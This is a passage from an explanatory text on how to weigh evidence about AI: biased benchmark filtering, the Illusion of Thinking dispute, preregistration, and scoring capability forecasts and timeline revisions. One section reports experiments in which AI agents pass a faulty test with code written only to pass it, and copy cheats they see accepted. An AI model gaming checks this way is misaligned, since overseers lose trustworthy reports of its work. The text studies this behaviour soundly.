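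A filter based on failure also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly is marked as failing. In the example above, suppose 5% of the drafts have wrong keys and the model's answers never match them. About 7.5% of the questions kept after one attempt then have wrong keys, and the share rises to about 15% if the designer keeps only questions that the model fails five times in a row. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It is unclear how much the filter contributed to this, because questions at the edge of current knowledge are also hard to check.

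People can instead filter a benchmark for quality, without looking at what models get wrong. *RealSWE* describes how 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable automatic checks, leaving the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Because the developers did not choose tasks by the models' answers, the bias in the table does not affect a model's score on them.

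Flawed tasks are concentrated among those that models fail. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of tasks that models often failed, which found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI gave both flawed tests and leakage as reasons to stop using the benchmark. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 are flawed and no model can pass them. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks fails 28 tasks, and just over a third of those are flawed. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails 14 or 15, and roughly two thirds of those are flawed. We therefore learn less about models from their remaining failures as they improve.

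Some benchmarks report their hardest tasks separately. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, for instance, describes a subset of 100. A low score on a hard subset is easier to interpret if the benchmark's makers judged difficulty by something other than the tested models' failures, such as the amount of code a solution must change.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers used puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

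The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size they failed completely and wrote less reasoning. The researchers concluded that the models had serious limits in carrying out logical steps. Critics replied that the test's design caused the failures.

One clear fault was that the Apple researchers included River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains, if the boat holds k people, the puzzle can be solved only when k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the researchers also tested larger groups with a boat that size. A perfect reasoner would have failed those puzzles too, so the failures were no evidence against the models.

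The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to judge. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 moves for 7 disks and 4,095 for 12. A model that knew the method perfectly but made an uncorrected mistake on one move in a thousand would solve the 7-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time. Its success rate would collapse even though its reliability on each move stayed the same. The Apple researchers also found that giving the models the solution method did not help. That counts against the idea that the models failed only because they could not discover the method, but we would expect the same result if they were making occasional mistakes while carrying it out.

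*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested several of the models under debate in a different format. It asked them for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than for all 32,767 moves, and they answered with very high accuracy. The comment takes this as evidence of intact reasoning and argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. But writing such a program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could recall it without planning anything. The comment also calls the test preliminary.

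The Apple researchers' best reply is that the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves would solve that puzzle about 99% of the time, so the length of the answer can't explain these failures. Impossible puzzles can't explain them either, because the researchers limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs.

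*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* partly supports both sides. It found that models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages, but easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. By the formula above, the boat in those larger puzzles must have held at least four, which lets the player repeat a simple routine. The models may therefore have been good at puzzles with a repeating pattern but weak at those that require careful search. This conclusion is narrower than saying that they could not reason or that their reasoning was intact.

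Both sides chose tests after seeing how such models behaved, but the tests were not all equally weak. Failing an 11-move puzzle is informative because a competent reasoner would almost certainly have solved it, while failing an impossible puzzle is not. The results apply only to models from 2025. Newer models have done very well on the long games in ARC-AGI-3.

### One experiment, 2,430 ways

Besides choosing which questions to ask, researchers who study how a model behaves must choose the wording of the instructions, the model, its settings and how to analyse the answers. Searching through these choices for the result they want is called specification search.

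Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much can depend on such choices. The example is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. Psychologists measure it with an index that Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1995:

(median estimate after the high number − median estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number).

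Suppose one group first considers whether a tower is taller than 100 metres, and another whether it is taller than 500. If their median estimates are 180 and 340 metres, the index is 160/400 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect. For people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

Vaccaro tested for anchoring with nine language models, three kinds of background instructions, three distances between the anchor and a typical answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers. This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse by choosing which version to report.

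Checking a result on several models may not help if the researcher also chooses the models. Vaccaro imagines a paper that reports the same human-like bias in three models from different companies. Suppose each of the three model families in the experiment had three members. The researcher could choose one model from each family in 27 ways and set everything else in 270 ways, which gives 7,290 possible checks. If each model showed a strong effect in a random 10% of versions, we would expect about seven of these checks to show it in all three models.

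Some of the variation reflects real differences between models and between questions. An anchor may, for example, affect a question about a river's length more than one about a city's population. With results this varied, a single version is weak evidence about language models in general. But the variation doesn't mean that anchoring in them is unreal, and Vaccaro does not claim that it does.

Vaccaro thinks the problem is worse here than in most research because trying another version takes only seconds and costs pennies. Psychologists have many choices too, but they must recruit and pay people each time. Ordinary benchmarks are also cheap to repeat, but their questions and scoring rule are already fixed.

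### Writing the choices down first

Preregistration would let readers see which choices came before the results. Vaccaro proposes a template for preregistering experiments in which AI systems act or make decisions.

| What researchers write down in advance | What this makes harder to hide |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, settings, date of access, and limits on length and retries | Changing the model or its settings after seeing results |
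| The full text of every instruction | Rewording until the expected answer appears |
| How many instructions and models they tried in pilot tests | Presenting the winner of a long search as a first attempt |
| The main outcome, the statistical test, and what to do with refusals or unusable answers | Choosing the measure or exclusions that give the best result |
| All the variants they will use to check the result | Reporting only the variants that agree |
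| Any rules for changing the design along the way | Inventing a reason for a change afterwards |

Researchers would also confirm that they had not started collecting data and say whether they would share the raw outputs. If another AI model marked the answers, they would register its version and instructions too.

The template allows adjustments. For example, researchers could register that they will switch to harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in a pilot test is above 90%. They can also explore freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory.

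### Is it worth the trouble?

In 2023 the economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration is useful for such cheap experiments. If an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, a researcher can run it many times before registering it, and a sceptic can easily run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can also easily search for a version that works.

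Vaccaro argues that publishing the code is not enough, even though anybody can then check the result, because the code reproduces only the version that the researchers reported, not the ones they abandoned. A critic could try other versions, but busy reviewers seldom will. This seems right about ordinary practice. But when an experiment takes few resources to run, it may be better to run the whole range of versions and publish all the results, as Vaccaro did with anchoring, than to register one of them.

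Vaccaro recommends combining the two where possible. This also answers the complaint that any single registered version is arbitrary, because researchers can register a set of models, wordings and settings, along with the rule for combining the results. Other critics worry that preregistration favours yes-or-no statistical tests or discourages surprises. Vaccaro replies that researchers can also register how they will estimate the size of an effect, and can still report unexpected findings, labelled as such.

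The most serious objection is that researchers can search first and register afterwards. The template asks them to disclose their pilot tests, but someone willing to cheat can lie about those too. Vaccaro thinks a public record at least makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also share their raw data.

Even an honest registration can mislead. Suppose a researcher tries 200 wordings, finds strong anchoring with only one, registers that wording and runs it again on new samples. The effect may well appear again, because it is real for that wording. Repeating the experiment protects her against a lucky run of answers, but it doesn't show readers that the effect appeared with only one wording in 200. They also need to know how many wordings she tried.

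Some evidence from other fields suggests that preregistration changes what researchers report. A large project in 2015 repeated 100 psychology studies. While 97% of the originals had found a statistically significant result, only 36% of the repetitions did, and the effects were about half as large. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more often find no effect. We would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may also choose different questions to study.

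The practice is still rare in AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI conferences and journals do not require it, although NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. They want it to become standard, but acknowledge that researchers elsewhere say it causes stress and makes projects longer.

Most published AI scores lack some basic information about how they were produced. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a setting or an instruction format, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%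 in about half the cases. For most of these results, readers therefore cannot reconstruct the version of the test that was run, or tell how many other versions went unreported.

### Seventeen experiments on cheating

Preregistration works for large experiments with AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they learn from one another to cheat. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected every correct solution. Agents could honestly submit code that failed this test or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code just to pass it.

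In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

Vaid predicted that agents would copy a cheat because its acceptance showed what the group tolerated. To test this, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its recorded verdict. The odds of copying were about 22 times as high when the record showed an acceptance as when it showed a rejection, an acceptance reversed by an audit, or no verdict.

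This result supports Vaid's explanation over another that Vaid considers, that agents simply learn from the record how to pass the faulty test. If that were all, the verdict should have made no difference. But most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected in the record, which we would not expect from Vaid's explanation alone. Both explanations are probably partly right. The size of the effect in the rejected cases is as informative about the cause as the successful prediction.

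Vaid also reports more complicated results. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty. In large networks, however, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours were mostly linked to one another, but Vaid says that the design had little power to detect such a difference. There were only 12 networks, and agents in the same network influenced each other, so the thousands of agents were not independent trials.

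The results of these experiments depend on the same kinds of choices as Vaccaro's. A team's instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With this sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even with an accepted cheat in view, and reported the faulty test all 84 times. A researcher who had tested only that model, or used only cheats written by people, would have found much less contagion.

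Preregistration makes it less likely that Vaid picked the reported comparisons out of a much longer list, but it cannot make these findings general. Vaid points out that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and that most experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted.

### When nobody planned the finding

An unplanned result can still be strong evidence if luck would be unlikely to produce it even across many comparisons. There were 30 cheaters out of 68 with the extra sentence and 4 out of 68 without it. If both groups had the same tendency to cheat, a difference at least this large would appear only about once in four million tries. Even if a researcher had tried 2,430 comparisons and reported the most striking one, the chance that at least one would look this extreme by luck would be no more than about 1 in 1,600. By contrast, a result that luck would produce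 once in 20 tries loses nearly all its weight after a search of only about 24 comparisons, as the earlier example showed.

A large effect can still have other explanations, such as a peculiar choice of tasks, but the details of a finding can sometimes rule these out. ERNIE's copying of the misspelling "examble" is strong evidence of a leak, whether or not anyone predicted it.

Planning a test in advance matters even less for claims that something is possible. If an AI system produces one correct proof of an open problem, then AI systems can prove such things, however many attempts failed first. A single case of a model cheating likewise shows that it can cheat. To estimate how often a model does either, we need to know how many attempts there were and how they were chosen.

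A researcher who notices a smaller pattern can turn it into a prediction by testing it on data she has not examined. If she has 1,000 conversations with a model, she can look for patterns in half of them and use the other half only to check what she finds. With AI systems, she can often go further and collect new data for a few dollars, using tasks, wordings and models that were not in the original data.

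## How much does a capability forecast gain when it comes true?

New data on an existing model may cost only a few dollars, but testing a claim about the pace of AI progress usually means waiting for new models. Suppose a researcher announces in January that the best AI model will score at least 80% on a certain chemistry test by December, and in November a model scores 83%. Her success does not show that the model knows chemistry, because her forecast would be correct even if the model got its 83% from leaked answers.

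Her success supports different conclusions depending on how she arrived at her figure. If she derived it from a theory of progress, such as that scores rise steadily with the computing power used in training, it supports that theory. If she drew a line through past scores, it supports her method of extrapolation. If she gave no reasons, we learn only that she may be a good forecaster, as with the person who predicts coin tosses in Maher's example. Companies can also make such a forecast come true by training their models for the test in question.

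Suppose one theory of progress gave a 40% probability to a score between 80% and 85%, and a rival theory gave it 5%. A score of 83% then favours the first theory by a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.4/0.05), whether the theories were stated before or after the test. A dated forecast is still useful because it shows outsiders that nobody changed these probabilities after seeing the score.

A vague forecast gains much less. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the leading American labs on "a major leaderboard". Its publisher counted this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in one website's web development ranking, but noted that this was a lead on one kind of task. There are many leaderboards, and their leaders change often. If the forecast had a 95% chance of coming true with Chinese labs catching up and a 70% chance otherwise,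 the hit has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often give probabilities, which a single result rarely proves right or wrong, but we can still score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

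The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100% (lower is better). If the rule used the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she could expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would encourage overconfidence.

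Another proper rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The difference between two forecasts' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. In base 2, the theory that gave the chemistry score a 40% probability gets −1.32 and its rival gets −4.32. The difference is 3, so the result favours the first theory by a factor of 2³, or 8. Over a series of forecasts, the differences add and the likelihood ratios multiply, provided that each forecast takes account of the earlier results.

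### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known early example of forecasts about a model that had not finished training. OpenAI based them on small models trained in similar ways with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

One forecast concerned GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. OpenAI fitted the formula

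L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to the small models, where C is the compute used in training and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run. The formula closely predicted the final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

Loss is hard to interpret, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. It assumed that

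−(average of log pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ,

where α and k are positive numbers estimated from the smaller models. Suppose k is 0.1 and a small model solves each problem in some group 25% of the time. With 1,000 times as much compute, the formula gives a pass rate of about 50%. If k were really 0.08 or 0.12, the pass rate would be about 45% or 55%. An accurate forecast over such a distance is therefore fairly strong evidence that performance follows the formula, at least for those problems.

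OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because nobody can estimate a trend in pass rates from models that almost never pass. But the forecast's success supports the method only for tasks that small models can sometimes do. People worried about dangerous abilities often want to know when a model will first do something no earlier model could. OpenAI gave an example of an ability that was hard to forecast. Models had been getting worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

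OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecasts before training ended, using only information from before training began. It published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders had to trust its account of the dates.

A forecast can appear to succeed because of how it was checked. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* compares an outsider's forecast of GPT-4's loss, 1.87, with an estimate of 1.85. It derives that estimate from GPT-4's MMLU score, using a line fitted to other models' losses and MMLU scores, not from an observed loss. The close match may be real, but it adds little evidence beyond the MMLU score.

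### What happened when others tried

A year after the GPT-4 report, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still described task-score forecasting as an unsolved problem in its title. It called for tests designed to give predictable results.

Multiple-choice tests show why a smooth improvement in loss need not produce a smooth improvement in scores. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most tempting wrong answer 35%. A larger model gives the right answer 40%. It will choose correctly if it gives the wrong answer 38%, but not if it gives it 42%. To forecast the score, we also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

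*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) measured how far ahead such forecasts remain useful. It held out the model trained with the most compute, fitted a formula to models trained with less, and compared the forecast with the held-out model's actual pass rate. On the benchmark tested, forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the held-out model's compute. Without such models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. GPT-4's HumanEval forecast extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 in compute, so its success may not be typical.

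### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best score on MATH was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%, and the best score on MMLU was about 68%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Both scores were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than expected, while progress in resisting deliberately misleading images was somewhat slower.

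The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day of the forecast deadline. The best score before it was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. Forecasts still need a deadline, since otherwise the forecasters could choose when to stop counting, but a deadline can make one published result look like a broad failure to understand progress.

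The forecasters' ranges were also too narrow. Suppose two people both centre bell-curve forecasts on 12.7%, one with a standard deviation of 10 points and the other with 25. A result of 15% would favour the narrower forecast by a factor of about 2.4, but the actual result of 50.3% favours the wider one by a factor of about 150. The ranges were too narrow partly because the contest website limited how wide a range people could enter. But a separate group that Steinhardt paid for a forecast without this limit still put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026, four years after the actual result.

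In July 2022, after this surprise, Steinhardt publicly registered his own forecasts for the following June. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. The contest's forecasters did well on MATH but again greatly underestimated MMLU. Two results near the middle of a forecast are encouraging but weak evidence of skill. A well-calibrated forecaster would see both results fall in the middle half of her ranges a quarter of the time, and a forecaster whose ranges were much too wide would see this more often.

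Steinhardt also graded his reasoning, which gives more information about the theory behind a forecast. He had expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because of larger, generally better models, and they did. For MATH, he had listed several likely improvements and could easily imagine them adding about 14 points in total. The gain was about 18 points. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he had forgotten that new models would train on more data as well as be larger. A forecaster who gets the number right because two such errors cancel out has less reason to trust the same reasoning next year.

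Some people also knew results before the public did. In the discussion of Steinhardt's second report, one participant said they had chosen not to answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. If they had answered, they would have been like the scientist who secretly gathers evidence and then announces it as a prediction.

### The 2025 survey

A later survey asked people in late 2024 and early 2025 to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 participants' forecasts with the results. Many participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

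| Question | Level given as the starting point | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
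| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, and much better than those in Steinhardt's first contest. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Participants expected revenue to grow by two or three times in a year, but it grew by almost five times from its true level at the end of 2024. The survey's starting figure was also out of date.

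Some close matches are less impressive than they look. The 40% forecast for FrontierMath combined answers given before and after OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored far higher than earlier ones. The median answer was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The starting figure of 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement, while o3 scored under 19% on Epoch AI's tests, which were used to determine the result.

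The last column of the table cannot show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. All the ranges for one question are checked against the same number, so the 149 ranges for RE-Bench amount to far fewer than 149 independent tests. A fair check of one forecaster's calibration would need many questions.

The results also did little to settle the participants' largest disagreement. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the sceptics, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the sceptics' small advantage could easily have been luck. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still doubt that they help much in predicting when machines will replace workers. An accurate one-year benchmark forecast therefore gives little support to the same person's forecast for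 2030.

A high rank in a large survey is also weak evidence by itself, because some participants would rank highly by luck. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives ranks only for staff who agreed to be named.

The follow-up survey closed in January 2026 and covers the whole of that year, so its results are not yet in. Scoring forecasts before the year ends will find too many underestimates. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed a set of January forecasts in August, and one of them, about how long a software task AI could complete, had already seemed too cautious by early March. If someone forecasts that a score will reach 70% by December, a score of 80% in March shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high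 until December.

### One number for many benchmarks

Forecasters who extrapolate a benchmark score soon run into its ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if nobody ran them on the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

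On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028, which gives 4.4 units. This is a forecast in the ordinary sense, which others can score when the date comes.

The published index uses the same method with larger numbers. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the recent trend at about 14 points a year. On 11 November its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous one and ahead of the trend. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

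Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The jump could mean that progress has sped up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a steady trend would put the November record around 170 and a faster one around 174, with typical errors of 3 points in both cases. The result would then be about 2.4 times as likely under the faster trend as under the steady one. That is a reason to watch the next few models, but someone who had thought a speed-up unlikely should still doubt that one has happened.

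Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their method detects a speed-up. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when the simulated rate had not changed, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, a reported one would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

The choice of starting date matters too. In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which progress was almost twice as fast. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year covers the period since September 2024. A line that included the earlier, slower years would have made 174 look more surprising.

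### Is a backtest a prediction?

In a backtest, researchers make a forecast using only data from before some past date, then compare it with what happened. Ho and colleagues did this with data up to September 2024. Their straight-line forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

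In a backtest, the later scores are use-novel for the line's slope and height if they weren't used to fit it. But the people who chose a straight line already knew how the scores turned out, as if they had already seen a held-out test. They could have tried a curve, another starting date or a different set of benchmarks and reported whichever did best.

Ho and colleagues used hindsight to choose a difficult starting date for their forecast, just before reasoning models appeared, when a straight line was most likely to fail. The error was still small, which is better evidence for the method than a success from a date chosen to make it look good. But one difficult date does not show how the method usually performs. The researchers could run the forecast from every month for which they have data and publish all the errors.

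Later results can also affect a backtest of the index in a less obvious way. The method estimates the abilities of all models and the difficulty of all benchmarks together, so new scores can change the estimate for an old model. To recreate what a forecaster could have known in September 2024, researchers would have to recalculate the whole index using only the scores available then.

### Tests that change and sources that overlap

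Backtests and forecasts both assume that measurements mean the same thing from year to year. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited this assumption using public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

Many forecasters want to relate a model's ability to the compute used to train it. One popular measure of ability, from the research organisation METR, is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Costa found both figures for only seven of the 62 systems. The gaps were systematic, because open-weight models, which anybody can download, had compute estimates but no time horizons, while most closed models had no compute estimate. A line fitted to these seven may therefore describe a few companies' models in one period better than it describes AI in general.

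METR also replaced the first version of its test. For the seven systems measured on both versions, doubling the time horizon on the old version corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one. Progress that doubled time horizons every seven months on the old test would therefore appear as a doubling about every 5.8 months on the new one. Seven systems are too few to fix the conversion precisely, and the new test may be the better one. But a forecaster who joins old figures to new ones without converting them could mistake a change in the test for a change in progress.

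The audit also took 52 of its 71 quantitative results from METR's programme. If METR's tasks happen to suit language models, all 52 results will be too high, and a forecast that matches them has passed something closer to one test than to 52. Costa does not blame METR for this, and notes that its careful records made the audit possible. The 62 systems were a selected sample, so the percentages do not describe the whole field.

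Costa recommends that forecasters publish the exact version of the test, the harness and the rule for comparing versions, and fix their backtesting procedure in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, adds that too few forecasts have known results to judge who is well calibrated. It calls for independent organisations to check influential models of AI progress against events.

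### Grading your own scenario

The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It published its predictions and calculations, so readers can see how much this figure depends on grading choices.

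Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, and these were mostly on pace. Weighting all 15 equally gives an average of 75%, but the group thought this gave compute too much weight and averaged across categories instead. An error in the group's published curve affected the grade for METR's time horizon. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the group's 2025 model.

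We should test the model by the curve it implied, since a drawing error is no evidence against the model. But we should judge the forecasters by the curve they published, because readers relied on it and drawing it correctly was part of the job.

The group's written descriptions mostly matched events, but some would have been hard to get wrong, such as its prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. A reader also pointed out that the group had predicted "frequently" updated models without saying how often.

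### When is a revision learning?

Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but this can be hard to distinguish from protecting a theory by adjusting it after every failure. One check is whether someone could have predicted the direction of the revisions. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and thinks there is a 40% chance that next month's evidence will raise her figure to 80%. In the other cases, the evidence must lower her figure to 30% on average, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. If she expects the evidence to raise her figure on average, she should raise it now.

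A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters react too slowly, though a few such revisions can happen by chance. Sarma and colleagues describe a shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so a shift of that size need not mean that forecasters learned that much.

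The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included new data, a new version of a benchmark, and a lower threshold for automated coding, adopted after seeing a recent model. New data are a straightforward reason to revise a forecast. Lowering the threshold may also be right, but it makes the old and new dates harder to compare because they rest on different estimates of what automation requires.

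In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) left their dates almost unchanged but added new forecasting methods. They thought their existing method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to automate coding. Their preferred new method was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Changing a method because of weaknesses like these, before a failed forecast forces the change, looks more like learning than an attempt to rescue the method.

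A much larger revision came three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

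They used several methods to reach the new dates. In one, they took the thousands of possible futures their old model could generate and kept only those that matched the estimated speed-up. This gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later, because the model then implied slower growth.

Discarding futures that don't match the evidence is a standard way of learning from it, if the model is right. But a result to which the model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence against the model. Suppose we were 80% confident in the model beforehand, and the alternatives to it gave the speed-up a 30% chance. Our confidence in the model should then fall to about 35%. The remaining futures may match the speed-up and still be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model went wrong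 somewhere. They considered several explanations but did not firmly settle on one.

The size of the surprise also depends on METR's estimate, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. At the lower end, the August model would have done much better. The simpler methods that Lifland and colleagues added mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because they chose the methods after learning of the speed-up and more than one uses figures about Anthropic.

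The speed-up also puts events five months ahead of *AI 2027* by this measure, although earlier in the year the same group had found progress well behind the scenario. Both findings can be true because they compare different quantities and dates, but someone who wanted to praise or criticise the scenario could cite whichever suited them.

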